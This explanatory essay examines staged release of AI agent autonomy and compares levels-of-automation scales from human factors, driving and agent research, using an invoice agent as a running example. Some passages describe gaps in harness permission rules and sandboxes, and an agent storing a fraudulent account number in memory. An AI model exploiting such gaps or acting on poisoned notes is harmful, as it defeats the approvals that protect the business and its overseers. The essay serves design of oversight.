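# Granting AI agents autonomy in stages: what research on levels of automation can and cannot guide

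## What does it mean to release an agent's autonomy in stages?

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or buying things. Its granted autonomy is what it may do without a person's approval. Releasing that autonomy in stages means starting the agent under close checks and removing them one at a time, as evidence comes in that the agent works safely without them. Each decision to remove a check is a step up.

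Most agents of 2025 waited for a request, did one task and stopped. Companies now sell agents that keep notes about their users, start work without being asked and continue for hours or days, so the companies have to decide which checks to drop and when. Engineers and psychologists have studied a similar decision for decades in machines that people supervise rather than operate by hand, and have graded such machines on scales of automation since 1978.

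### The loop an agent runs in

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents of this kind work in much the same way. The software around the model, called the harness, combines standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command and report the output". The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a message with no tool call. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

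Suppose a joinery firm with nine employees uses an agent for its invoices. The bookkeeper asks it to enter the timber merchant's latest invoice and pay it. The model makes calls to search the mailbox, open the attached invoice and find the matching purchase order. The firm lets the agent read mail and files freely, so the harness runs these calls immediately. The next call would add a line to the ledger. The firm requires a permission prompt for this, which is a request that a person approve one action before the agent carries it out. The bookkeeper approves. The model then makes a call to pay £1,840, but she sees that the order was for £1,480 and refuses. The harness returns the refusal to the model as the result of its call, and the model writes a final message to her explaining that the two amounts differ and the invoice is unpaid.

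The model in this story never accesses the bank directly. It produces a request, and something else allows or blocks it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents the order in which its harness checks a request. First, code written by the developer can reject it. The harness then applies rules that forbid certain tools and rules that always require confirmation, followed by a general permission mode, and then rules that approve certain tools in advance. If none of these settles the request, the harness passes it to the developer's application, which can ask a person. One permission mode approves file edits inside a working folder, another approves nearly everything, and auto mode has a second model review actions such as shell commands.

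According to Anthropic, when a tool call is refused, Claude typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A rule may also cover less than its wording suggests. For example, a rule against writing to a given folder stops Claude's file tools and some shell commands, but a script that Claude runs can still open files there itself. Bolin describes a similar gap in OpenAI's agent, where the sandbox (a restricted area for running commands) covers the built-in command tool but leaves tools from outside suppliers to enforce their own limits. The autonomy a firm believes it has granted can therefore differ from what its settings permit, and any plan for staged autonomy depends on the two matching.

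The model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, and everything in a session accumulates in the prompt. When the prompt nears that limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without user involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability and the environment it works in, so the model's skill at bookkeeping does not settle where the firm should put its permission prompts. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak one can have a good deal of it on a simple, well-defined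 job. One example in the paper is an agent whose only tool is a calculator, running unwatched in the background all day. The paper grades autonomy by the user's role, from operator at the lowest level to observer at the highest.

Evaluators often overlook this distinction. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, reports that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Such a score shows how often the invoice agent gets a payment right without supervision. Whether the firm should let it do so also depends on how much a wrong payment would cost, whether the bank could recall it, and who would notice the mistake.

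*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil assigns each agent a capability level and, separately, an allowed level. The allowed level cannot exceed the capability level, and how far below it the company sets it depends on the risk of the particular use. For example, an agent that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data could run the whole repair from a single stated goal, but a person has to approve its consequential actions because an uncontrolled repair job can corrupt the data of every system downstream. Another agent supports engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks, but the company only lets it advise because there is no independent record to check its conclusions against, and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

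ExxonMobil can also move the data agent up or back a level without reassessing its capability, which is what a staged release requires. All this comes from the company's own staff, who explain their reasoning but give no error rates for either agent. It is good evidence that a firm can deliberately give an agent less autonomy than it can handle, but it doesn't show whether ExxonMobil chose the right levels.

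Feng and colleagues acknowledge one limit of this separation. A test of unaided success would rate an agent that can earn money entirely alone as more dangerous than one that needs its user to click "approve", yet the risks are about the same if the user approves readily. A check lowers an agent's granted autonomy on paper even if nobody uses it to stop anything.

### Memory, self-initiation and long horizons

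The discussion below concerns three powers. Memory is information an agent stores in one session and uses in later ones. Self-initiation means starting a task without a request for that task. Working over a long horizon means running for hours or days before a person reviews the result. Researchers also measure a model's capability by its "time horizon", the length of task, in terms of the time a skilled person needs, that it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. That measure is separate from how long the joinery firm permits its agent to run.

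OpenAI held back some of ChatGPT agent's powers when it launched the product in July 2025. It switched off ChatGPT's memory feature for the agent to prevent misuse, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI launches a general purpose agent in ChatGPT*. An OpenAI spokesperson told Sherwood News that the company had trained the agent to ask permission for tasks with real-world consequences, such as purchases, and to refuse high-risk ones like banking. Isa Fulford, who worked on the agent, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that users started every task for the time being, and that memory and unprompted work should come later.

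In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, agents that keep working after the user has left and carry context from one app to another, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises that they learn what matters to the user and find ways to help "before you ask". OpenAI kept some checks on what dots can do. A dot can find that a television has dropped in price since the user bought it, but it starts the refund request only after the user approves. When it looks for useful work in the background, it reads the user's connected apps with tools that cannot change anything. In one of OpenAI's launch examples, quoted by Reynar (2026) in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, an early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication, and his dot prepared the invoice and "sent it after his approval".

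The joinery firm can follow the same path, starting by giving its agent memory. The agent stores notes that the timber merchant bills delivery separately and that the bookkeeper accepts differences of less than £20, so she no longer has to explain either. But she used to reread her instructions whenever she repeated them. Now a wrong note, such as a new account number copied from a fraudulent email, can affect every later session without anyone reading it.

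With self-initiation, the agent watches the mailbox and starts on each invoice as it arrives, even at night. It also finds a finished kitchen that the firm never billed and drafts the invoice. Previously, the bookkeeper's request served as an unplanned check, because she had decided that the task should happen and was at her desk when it did.

Then the firm gives the agent the year-end accounts, which means two days of matching every bank transaction to an entry in the ledger. On short tasks, the bookkeeper saw each result within minutes and could correct it before the next task. Now, if the agent puts a supplier in the wrong category in the first hour, the error can spread through hundreds of entries before she opens the file.

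The firm may leave the permission prompt for payments unchanged throughout these changes. The agent has gained three powers but still cannot send money without approval, so a scale that counted only prompts would show no change. Yet the approval is now a weaker check. When the bookkeeper refused the £1,840 payment, she had asked for it a few minutes earlier and had the order in mind. If the same prompt reaches her at eight in the morning, for a task she did not start and based on a note she has never read, she knows far less about what she is approving.

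### From staged models to staged permissions

The idea of releasing AI in stages is older than agents. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of four versions because it feared people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and spam. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI released the version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. The gaps gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and apply what it had learned from a smaller model to the next one up, and gave everyone else time to adapt.

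Evidence influenced OpenAI's decisions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small last increase made it more inclined to publish the largest version. The evidence on detection was less favorable. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working detector of machine-written text would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. By November its own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. It still published the model, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had planned to go ahead unless partners' findings or malicious use gave it a reason to stop. The alternative is to hold back until the evidence reaches a set standard, and anyone staging an agent's autonomy has to choose between these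 two rules.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, later listed staged release as one of several ways to publish a model and described a case where it failed. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the model itself, but the model leaked after 12 days.

Staging autonomy means changing the checks on a model's actions while access to the model stays the same. Companies often stage access at the same time, and the two are easy to confuse. Dots went first to subscribers on OpenAI's Pro plan, partly because they need a lot of computing power and partly, as Sam Altman told Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*, so that the company could learn how people use them. In December OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan, which widened access but did not let a dot buy anything without approval.

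A firm can also revoke a permission after granting it, which no company can do with a published model, though it may not be able to recover a payment the agent has already sent. The evidence also differs. OpenAI had to draw conclusions about a larger model from a smaller one, whereas the joinery firm has a record of the same agent it plans to give more autonomy. But a bookkeeper was catching the agent's mistakes during that period, so the firm still has to work out how the agent will perform without her.

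### Supervisory control

Human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines and designs the work to suit them, calls the bookkeeper's new position supervisory control. A person sets goals, watches and intervenes while a machine does the work. Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer who did much to define the subject, described operators who give a computer instructions from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer handles the moment-to-moment control. One attraction was that engineers could automate what they understood and leave the rest to the supervisor, rather than solve the whole problem at once.

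Supervisory control commonly takes one of two forms. In one, the machine carries out an instruction, reports back and waits for the next. In the other, it runs continuously, and a person checks on it occasionally and steps in when something seems wrong. The invoice agent began in the first form. It moves to the second when it can start tasks itself and work on them for long periods, and the bookkeeper's job changes from giving instructions and reading reports to monitoring work she did not start.

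Human factors researchers have scales for how much a machine does alone, and they have long documented how people fail when they supervise one. A firm in the joiners' position would want to know whether the scales can put the steps in order, for example whether memory should come before self-initiation, or whether small payments without approval should come before both. It would also want to know what evidence each step should need, such as how many correct payments, of what kinds and over how many months, the agent should make before the bookkeeper stops checking them.

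## What do levels-of-automation scales measure?

A level of automation is a position on an ordered scale of how a person and a machine divide a decision or an action. Most later scales descend from the one in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). The report reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors, and it put in order ten of the ways a computer could share that work.

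### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

| Level | What the computer does | What changes for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most, carries out a decision the person has already made | The person finds the options and chooses between them |
| 2 | Finds the options | No longer has to search, but still chooses |
| 3 | Finds the options and suggests one | Has a recommendation to follow or ignore |
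| 4 | Chooses an action | Decides only whether to do what the computer chose |
| 5 | Chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approves the action but no longer performs it |
| 6 | Chooses an action and announces it in time for the person to stop it | Has to object, because silence lets the action go ahead |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports afterwards | Can no longer stop the action, only learn of it |
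| 8 | Does the whole job and reports if asked | Has to ask in order to find out |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports if it judges that the person should know | No longer controls what he or she learns |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, does it, and decides whether to report | No longer decides that the job should happen |

The permission prompt on the joinery firm's payments is Level 5. At Level 6, the agent would tell the bookkeeper that it would pay the timber merchant £1,840 at noon unless she objected. She would have the same information and the same power to refuse at both levels, but if she did nothing, the payment would go through only at Level 6.

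The steps between levels differ in kind. Up to Level 4, the computer takes over more of the thinking, and at Levels 5 and 6 it also acts, subject to the person's consent. Levels 7, 8 and 9 give the computer the same power to act and differ only in what it tells the person afterwards. At Level 10, it also decides whether there is a job to do.

Sheridan and Verplank's original table had separate columns for the human's functions and the computer's. The version that later papers usually cite has a single column, worded mostly from the computer's side, which hides what the person has to do at each level. At Level 6, the bookkeeper has to be available before noon, read the notice and know enough to object. A designer working from the short version, in which the computer allows the human a limited time for a veto, could think a notice sent at two in the morning was enough. The short version also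 describes Level 10 as a computer that decides everything and ignores the human, so a reader can easily miss that in the original the computer also decided whether to do the job.

### What a level leaves unsaid

A level on Sheridan's scale describes the relationship between human and machine, but gives little information about the work. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a paper for the US Air Force, Miller (2005) wrote that Sheridan's levels measure authority, meaning whether the machine must get approval, must report, or doesn't have to do either. He argued that a system can also have more automation in two other ways.

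One dimension is abstraction, meaning how broad a task the machine can accept. In Miller's example, one subordinate can act on "Get me to LAX on Monday", while another needs to be told which website to book through and to add a hotel and a car. The other dimension is resources. An assistant who may commit $5,000 of the company's credit has more autonomy than one who must bring every decision over $100 to the boss.

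The joinery firm could change both without changing the level. It could replace "pay this invoice" with "keep our suppliers paid" and raise the largest payment the agent may propose from £500 to £20,000. If the bookkeeper still approves each payment, the agent stays at Level 5.

Miller also proposed seven kinds of authority, from none to full. One of these, which he called monitoring, is missing from the ten levels. In it, the person plans and acts while the machine watches and offers criticism. His "override" category resembles Level 6, and he warned that a supervisor may not intervene in time, or may destabilise the system by intervening. A supervisor can therefore have the formal right to stop a system that runs too fast for anyone to use that right.

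### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be automated to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so describing a system takes four levels instead of one.

In a hospital, a machine that alerts a nurse to an abnormal heartbeat automates the first stage. Software that combines several symptoms into a diagnosis automates the second, and software that recommends a treatment automates the third. A pump that delivers the drug automates the fourth.

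A system can have a high level of automation at one stage and a low level at another because each stage produces a result that either a person or a machine can use. One hospital could let software make the whole diagnosis and leave the treatment entirely to a doctor. Another could have the doctor make the diagnosis and type it into a program that selects the treatment. On a scale with a single number, both hospitals would count as partly automated, though their doctors do different work and would miss different errors.

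Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels mostly concern the third stage, the choice of action, though from Level 5 upwards they also cover carrying it out. They hardly distinguish between ways of gathering and analysing information. For example, an invoice agent could be at Level 5 whether it shows the bookkeeper every email or only those it classifies as relevant. In the second case, she approves payments based on a selection she didn't make.

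Miller accepted the four stages but considered them a coarse grouping of tasks that a designer could divide much further. His example is a drone mission to photograph a target. The supervisor might require approval for the take-off, give the machine full authority over the flight to the target, and let it only recommend how to take the photograph. An agent's permissions can be divided just as finely. For example, the joinery firm's agent reads files freely but needs approval to change the ledger.

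### Degree of automation

A profile with four entries describes a system better than one number does, but it makes two systems harder to compare. Human factors researchers therefore combine levels and stages into a measure they call the degree of automation. It rests on three postulates, each of which assumes that everything else about the two systems is equal:

1. A higher level at the same stage is more automation.
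2. The same level at a later stage is more automation.
3. It follows that a system with higher levels, at more stages, has more automation.

The second postulate reflects the fact that later stages are closer to the action, and that designers who automate a late stage have usually automated the earlier ones too. Researchers have agreed on this assumption but have not measured it.

The invoice agent is a case where these postulates give an answer. In the acquisition stage, it searches for the invoice and the order, and in analysis it checks one against the other. In selection, it chooses whether to pay, query or hold the invoice, and in implementation it transfers the money. Three levels of automation (manual, low and high) are enough for this purpose.

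| Arrangement | Acquisition | Analysis | Selection | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | High | High | Low | High |
| Unprompted | High | High | High | High |
| Checker | High | High | Manual | Manual |
| Adviser | High | Low | Low | Manual |

In the first row, which is the firm's present arrangement, the agent proposes a payment, the bookkeeper decides, and the agent sends the money. In the second row, the firm has removed the prompt, so the agent also decides. The rows differ only at the decision stage, where the unprompted agent has the higher level. By the first postulate, it has the higher degree of automation, so removing the prompt is a move up the scale as well as a step up in the sense used here.

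The last two rows describe agents that leave all payments to the bookkeeper. The checker compares each invoice with its order and reports whether they match, and she decides what to do. The adviser shows the two documents side by side with the differences highlighted and leaves her to judge whether they match, but it then suggests paying, querying or holding the invoice.

The checker counts as more automated under the first postulate because it has the higher level at the earlier stage, but the adviser counts as more automated under the second because it has automation at a later stage where the checker has none. Neither postulate takes priority, so they don't settle which system is more automated.

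Assigning numbers to the levels does not settle which agent ranks higher. If manual counts as 0, low as 1 and high as 2, both agents score 4. If high counts as 3 instead, the checker leads by 6 to 5. If high stays at 2 but selection counts double, because choosing to pay matters more than reading an invoice, the adviser leads by 5 to 4. All three scoring methods respect the order of the levels, and nothing in the postulates makes one of them correct.

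For this reason the measure is ordinal. It can rank some systems, but it has no unit for the distance between them. Researchers can't weigh a high level of analysis against a low level of selection, because nobody has established a unit for how much automation each contributes. Averages and ratios are also meaningless on an ordinal scale. Level 8 does not mean twice as much automation as Level 4, and the step from 5 to 6 need not be the same size as the step from 8 to 9.

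The order is also only partial. The prompted agent ranks above both the checker and the adviser, but neither of those ranks above the other. The firm could start with either and move to the prompted agent later, and the measure doesn't show which start is better. Experiments offer little help with that choice. Researchers have pooled 18 experiments to study how the degree of automation affects the people supervising it, but none of the 18 compared a pair like the checker and the adviser.

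The firm also cannot use the measure to decide how much evidence to require before each step. Moving from prompted to unprompted changes only one entry in the table, but it removes the bookkeeper's only chance to stop a wrong payment.

### The six levels for driving

The scale best known to the public is the one for cars. SAE International, an engineering association that publishes vehicle standards, first issued it in 2014 as J3016. The current revision, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), appeared in September 2026 and kept the six levels but gave them new short descriptions. Level 3, called "conditional driving automation" in SAE International's 2021 edition, is now described as automated driving under defined conditions, with a human needed after an alert or an evident malfunction.

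| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | If the system fails or leaves its conditions | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | No driving automation |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System does both | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Person takes over | Limited conditions |
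| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever and whenever a human could drive |

SAE defines the dynamic driving task as steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there. The system performs the whole task from Level 3 upwards. Below Level 3, the driver "must constantly supervise", even when the car is doing all the steering and braking, according to a chart for the public by SAE International (2021).

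Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether a person or the system provides the fallback, which is the response when something breaks or the car leaves the conditions its makers designed it for. Whichever is responsible must then keep driving or bring the car to what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, for instance by parking it on the hard shoulder. SAE International's 2018 edition treats fallback as a separate function from driving because a system may be able to do one but not the other. A system that can perform its own fallback when there is a clear shoulder beside it is still Level 3 if it needs a person when there isn't.

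Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation* reported that, under the 2021 revision, the person in a Level 3 car may have only a few seconds to get ready. If the person does not respond, the car may do something cruder, such as stopping in its lane, an example given in the international version of the standard (ISO/SAE International, 2021). At Level 4, safety does not depend on the person's response. SAE International's *Automated driving* (2014) already defined that level as one where the system can handle the driving even if a human fails to respond properly to a request to intervene.

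A Level 4 car can drive itself only under certain conditions, which SAE calls its operational design domain. These can include the type of road, the area, the weather and the speed. Waymo's driverless taxis are a current example of Level 4 (Božović, 2026, *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*). A Level 5 car would have to drive itself in all conditions in which a person can drive.

Below Level 5, the range of conditions in which a feature can operate does not affect its SAE level. One of SAE's examples of Level 4 is a vehicle that carries passengers along a set route inside a corporate campus. It ranks above a Level 3 feature that could drive in traffic jams on every motorway in a country. SAE has in effect settled the kind of trade-off that prevented a ranking of the checker and the adviser, by putting fallback first and using operating conditions only to separate Level 5 from Level 4.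 That produces a complete order, but the order depends on a choice about what matters most.

Both ideas would help describe the invoice agent, and neither appears in the ten levels of 1978. The firm could set operating conditions by limiting unprompted payments to suppliers already on file and amounts under £500. It would also have to say what happens when the agent receives an invoice outside those limits at night. The agent might leave the invoice unpaid until morning, a fallback it can carry out alone, or it might need the bookkeeper at once.

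### What J3016 leaves out

The dynamic driving task excludes what SAE calls strategic functions, such as scheduling a trip and choosing the destination. A car that drove itself anywhere on request and a car that also decided when to go out would both be Level 5. Sheridan and Verplank's Level 10 included deciding whether to do a job, but J3016 has no level for that decision.

SAE also leaves out systems that act only for a moment. Automatic emergency braking can stop a car without the driver's consent, but it doesn't count as driving automation because the driver's role is the same before and after. Warnings don't count either, so a car could become much better protected against crashes and stay at Level 0.

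The level applies to a feature in use, and one car can have features at different levels. SAE's 2018 edition describes a vehicle with Level 1 cruise control, Level 1 lane centring and a Level 3 feature for traffic jams. The vehicle's level depends on which of these the driver has switched on, so the term "a Level 3 car" is imprecise.

A more serious omission for anyone relying on a supervisor is that the levels describe the role a person is expected to play, not whether the person performs it. SAE gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control. The feature stays at Level 1, and the person still has the role of driver "even while they are neglecting it". Similarly, the definition of Level 2 doesn't require a manufacturer to check that the driver is paying attention. On the older scale, the invoice agent would stay at Level 5 even if the bookkeeper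 stopped reading the payments and approved them all.

### What their authors said the scales were for

Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model to designers as "an objective basis" for choosing which functions of a system to automate, and how far, but said that it does not prescribe what to automate. The stages and levels only set out the choices. The designer then judges each choice by other criteria, first by how well people perform with that kind and level of automation, and second by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action.

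The model gives the joinery firm only the table of arrangements. The firm would still need to find out how many errors the bookkeeper catches in each arrangement, how often the agent is wrong, and what a mistaken payment costs. Other researchers doubt that ordered levels help designers even that much.

SAE makes a smaller claim for its driving automation standard, J3016. The 2018 edition lists among its purposes clarifying the driver's role, helping lawmakers define what a rule covers, and giving engineers and the public a common vocabulary. It calls the standard descriptive rather than normative, and the levels imply no order in which manufacturers should release features, so a company may release a Level 4 shuttle without ever having sold a Level 3 car. The 2026 revision adds that J3016 "is not a safety standard", so a car's level is not evidence that it drives safely.

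## Can such a scale describe an AI agent?

The six driving levels cover only one job, but an AI agent can do any job its tools allow. So researchers who wanted a comparable scale for agents first had to choose what should change from one level to the next. One group chose the role left to the user, while others chose features of the agent's code or a longer list of properties.

### Five roles for the user

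*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision. Only the user's role changes across its five levels, while the model, its tools, the computer it works on and the user's request stay the same. In the paper's example, the agent can browse the web, run code and write documents, and the user asks it to help explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

As an operator, the user plans the research and asks the agent for search terms and summaries. A collaborator divides the plan with the agent and can take over any of its work. A consultant comments on the plan and the findings and can pause the agent, but may be unable to take over. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to take a consequential action. An observer can only read a log and press an emergency off-switch.

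| Level | User's role | How the joinery firm's bookkeeper would work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Pays each invoice herself and asks the agent to find the matching order |
| 2 | Collaborator | Gives the agent the routine invoices, keeps the disputed ones and can take any of them back |
| 3 | Consultant | Comments on the agent's plan for the month's payments, and the agent revises it |
| 4 | Approver | Hears from the agent when it needs a password or wants to send money |
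| 5 | Observer | Reads the log and can only shut the agent down |

The firm's present arrangement is Level 4. Suppose the firm stops requiring approval for ledger entries, then for payments under £100, and then for payments under £500 to suppliers on file. Each change gives the agent more autonomy, but it stays at Level 4 because the bookkeeper still approves the larger payments. It would reach Level 5 only when she could no longer approve anything. Nearly every decision a cautious firm would face about the agent's autonomy therefore falls within a single level.

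Feng and colleagues define a user as the human or AI that issues the initial request. A firm could have one agent send invoices to a second agent and approve the second agent's payments. The second agent would then be at Level 4, where the user acts as an approver, even though no person had looked at a payment.

The paper proposes an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. A tester runs the agent on a set of tasks without helping it, and if its score reaches a chosen threshold, the agent is at Level 5. If it falls short, the tester runs the tasks again with approvals and refusals, then with advice, and so on until the agent passes. This procedure mixes up the limits a developer sets with the agent's skill, which the paper set out to separate. One agent can fail the first run because its developer made it stop for an approval that never comes, and another because it makes mistakes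 that a person would have caught. The procedure could put both at Level 4.

Other scales deliberately link autonomy and capability. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) says that "Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues, treats autonomy as a central axis of both capability and risk. Linking the two suits someone tracking how far AI has come, but it is less helpful to the joinery firm, because the firm has to decide how much to permit an agent whose skill it already knows.

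### Two agents at Level 4

Suppose the firm has two invoice agents, both at Level 4 because the bookkeeper approves their payments before they send money. One forgets everything when a session ends, and the other keeps notes about suppliers. Only the second could propose a payment to an account number that it copied into its notes from a fraudulent email last month.

Suppose one agent waits for requests while the other starts on invoices as they arrive. The second is harder to place on the scale because the definition of a user depends on a request. If the bookkeeper told the agent in March to deal with all incoming invoices, that instruction can count as the initial request for everything that follows, and the two agents have the same level. But nobody asked for a bill for the finished kitchen, so the agent has no user for that job, and a scale of user roles gives it no level. A broader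 instruction in March, such as "keep our books in order", would have covered the bill, which means the agent's place on the scale would depend on how the bookkeeper worded a message months ago.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes agents at Levels 3 and 5 as working over long periods, but it doesn't define either level by how long an agent runs. An agent that works for two days before asking permission to make a payment is at Level 4, and so is one that asks after two minutes, because the user's role in both cases is to approve the action.

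The five roles clearly grade how involved the user is, as Feng and colleagues intended. But a firm that used them to plan a release could give its agent all three powers and still truthfully report that the agent had stayed at Level 4.

### Profiles and scorecards

One response is to give an agent several grades. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and combine the four grades into an "agentic profile". A profile can distinguish agents with equal autonomy. For example, closing the year's accounts is a more complex goal than paying one invoice, and an agent that also answers customers is more general than one that only keeps the books. Memory and the right to start work are not among the four dimensions, so a profile would show them only indirectly. The survey *Defining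 AI Agents* also lists autonomy as one of five dimensions, and puts memory under another, temporal coherence.

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, scored agents from their source code without running them. This costs less than watching an agent at work and avoids any harm it might do during a test. The method rates five features as lower, middle or higher in autonomy:

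- the actions the agent can take
- the environment it runs in
- how freely its parts interact
- how often it consults a person
- how well a person can follow what it does

Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for agents. Eight got the top rating for actions, meaning they could run arbitrary code, and seven got the top rating for consultation, meaning they never consulted the user. The raters agreed fairly well overall (Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). Agreement on actions was only 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools, which a reviewer of the toolkit's features may miss.

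The invoice agent fits this scorecard badly. The scorecard's options for consultation are that an agent always consults the user, consults only about when to stop, or never consults. An agent that reads files freely but asks before making payments matches none of these. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, leaving open whether an agent that asks only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that asks after every mouse click.

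Code settings can also be a misleading guide to autonomy. A developer can set an AutoGen agent to ask for human input after every step, yet let it continue after a delay if nobody replies. On the 1978 scale, that agent is at Level 6 and one that waits for consent is at Level 5, but both have the input setting that earns the lowest autonomy rating.

The scorecard has no entry for stored notes, and the memory limits mentioned in its environment rating refer to the computer's working memory. Cihon and colleagues also left out the agent's initiative and the breadth of its goals, which depend on the model and on how a firm deploys it. The scorecard covers run length only partly. It separates agents with a limit on their rounds of interaction from agents with none, but it would rate a limit of 20 rounds the same as a limit of 20,000.

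Companies can use the framework by Liu and colleagues to rate the risk of agents they have built. It adopts the five user roles and adds twelve dimensions, each scored from 1 to 3. The "persistence" dimension gives an agent 1 if it has no memory, 2 if it remembers within a session, and 3 if it has long-term memory. Another dimension, "temporal coupling", runs from isolated actions through chained workflows to continuous feedback loops. It comes closest to run length, but it measures how much one action depends on another rather than how long the agent works. No dimension covers who started the task.

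Different scores on the twelve dimensions can still produce the same final rating. A single 3 puts an agent in the highest of three risk tiers, so that good scores on the other eleven dimensions cannot offset one serious danger. The invoice agent reaches that tier as soon as it has long-term memory, so letting it then start its own work and run for two days does not change its rating. It may even be in the highest tier on its first day, since a payment the bank cannot recall would score 3 for reversibility. The framework also averages the scores, but the average never changes the tier, because the lowest tier already requires a 1 on every dimension. This caution is reasonable when a risk officer is choosing which agents need an outside review, but once an agent is in the highest tier, its rating cannot help a firm choose which power to grant next.

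### Why airlines dropped their levels

A working group of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, reported in *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013) that several airlines had started with rigid definitions of levels in their automation policies. After training and flying with these definitions, several concluded that they "assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist".

An airliner has an autopilot, an autothrottle that controls engine power, a flight director that shows the pilot where to steer, and a flight management system that holds the route. Pilots select these independently and in different combinations, so the combinations don't fall into a single order from least to most automated. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. The working group learned this from interviews and didn't say exactly how many airlines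 were involved, but the people it interviewed had tried levels in practice and weren't defending a theory.

With a scale of levels, it also seems natural to retreat by dropping to the lowest one. Some airlines advised confused pilots to turn off all the automation and fly manually. The FAA group thought this advice might be too simple, because in some aircraft it can be better to disconnect the autopilot but keep the automatic thrust.

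The joinery firm can switch its agent's powers on or off separately, much as a pilot can with the autopilot and autothrottle. Memory, self-initiation and long runs give eight combinations. A scale that adds one power at a time includes only four of them. If it adds memory first, it has no level for an agent that starts work on its own but keeps no notes, though a firm worried about false notes might prefer such an agent.

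The Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that levels of autonomy had been "unproductive" as a scientific basis for a development roadmap (quoted in Shneiderman, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). A plan to grant an AI agent autonomy in stages is a roadmap of this kind.

A third case, from oil drilling, is described by two human factors researchers, Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. At a petroleum engineers' workshop in September 2014, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at Schlumberger, presented Sheridan and Verplank's levels and a later scale. He asked whether anyone there found the idea useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson, who was in the audience, asked if he had understood correctly, Chapman replied that the engineers considered levels an abstraction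 that was not "fit for purpose" for drilling automation. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one workshop and Jamieson and Skraaning oppose levels, but a technical group on drilling automation had by then been reviewing the idea for five or six meetings.

Kaliardos (2022), who works at the FAA, writes in *Enough Fluff* that the agency's specialists do not use automation categories when they approve an aircraft's design, because categories leave out detail the specialists need. An aircraft may have hundreds of functions, and the specialists examine how the designers have implemented each one.

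He uses the driving levels to show how quickly the detail grows. He counts three functions (steering, controlling speed and responding to events) in normal operation and in fallback, each with and without a check on driving conditions, which makes 12 states. Separating decisions from actions makes 24. SAE reduced these states, and the ways a car might combine them or divide them between the driver and the system, to six levels.

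The FAA has since kept categories but applied them to smaller units. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) starts from the principle that designers automate particular tasks, not the aircraft, and gives four categories for a task:

- **Assistive:** the pilot does the task with help.
- **Supervised:** the automation does the task while the pilot monitors it and can take over.
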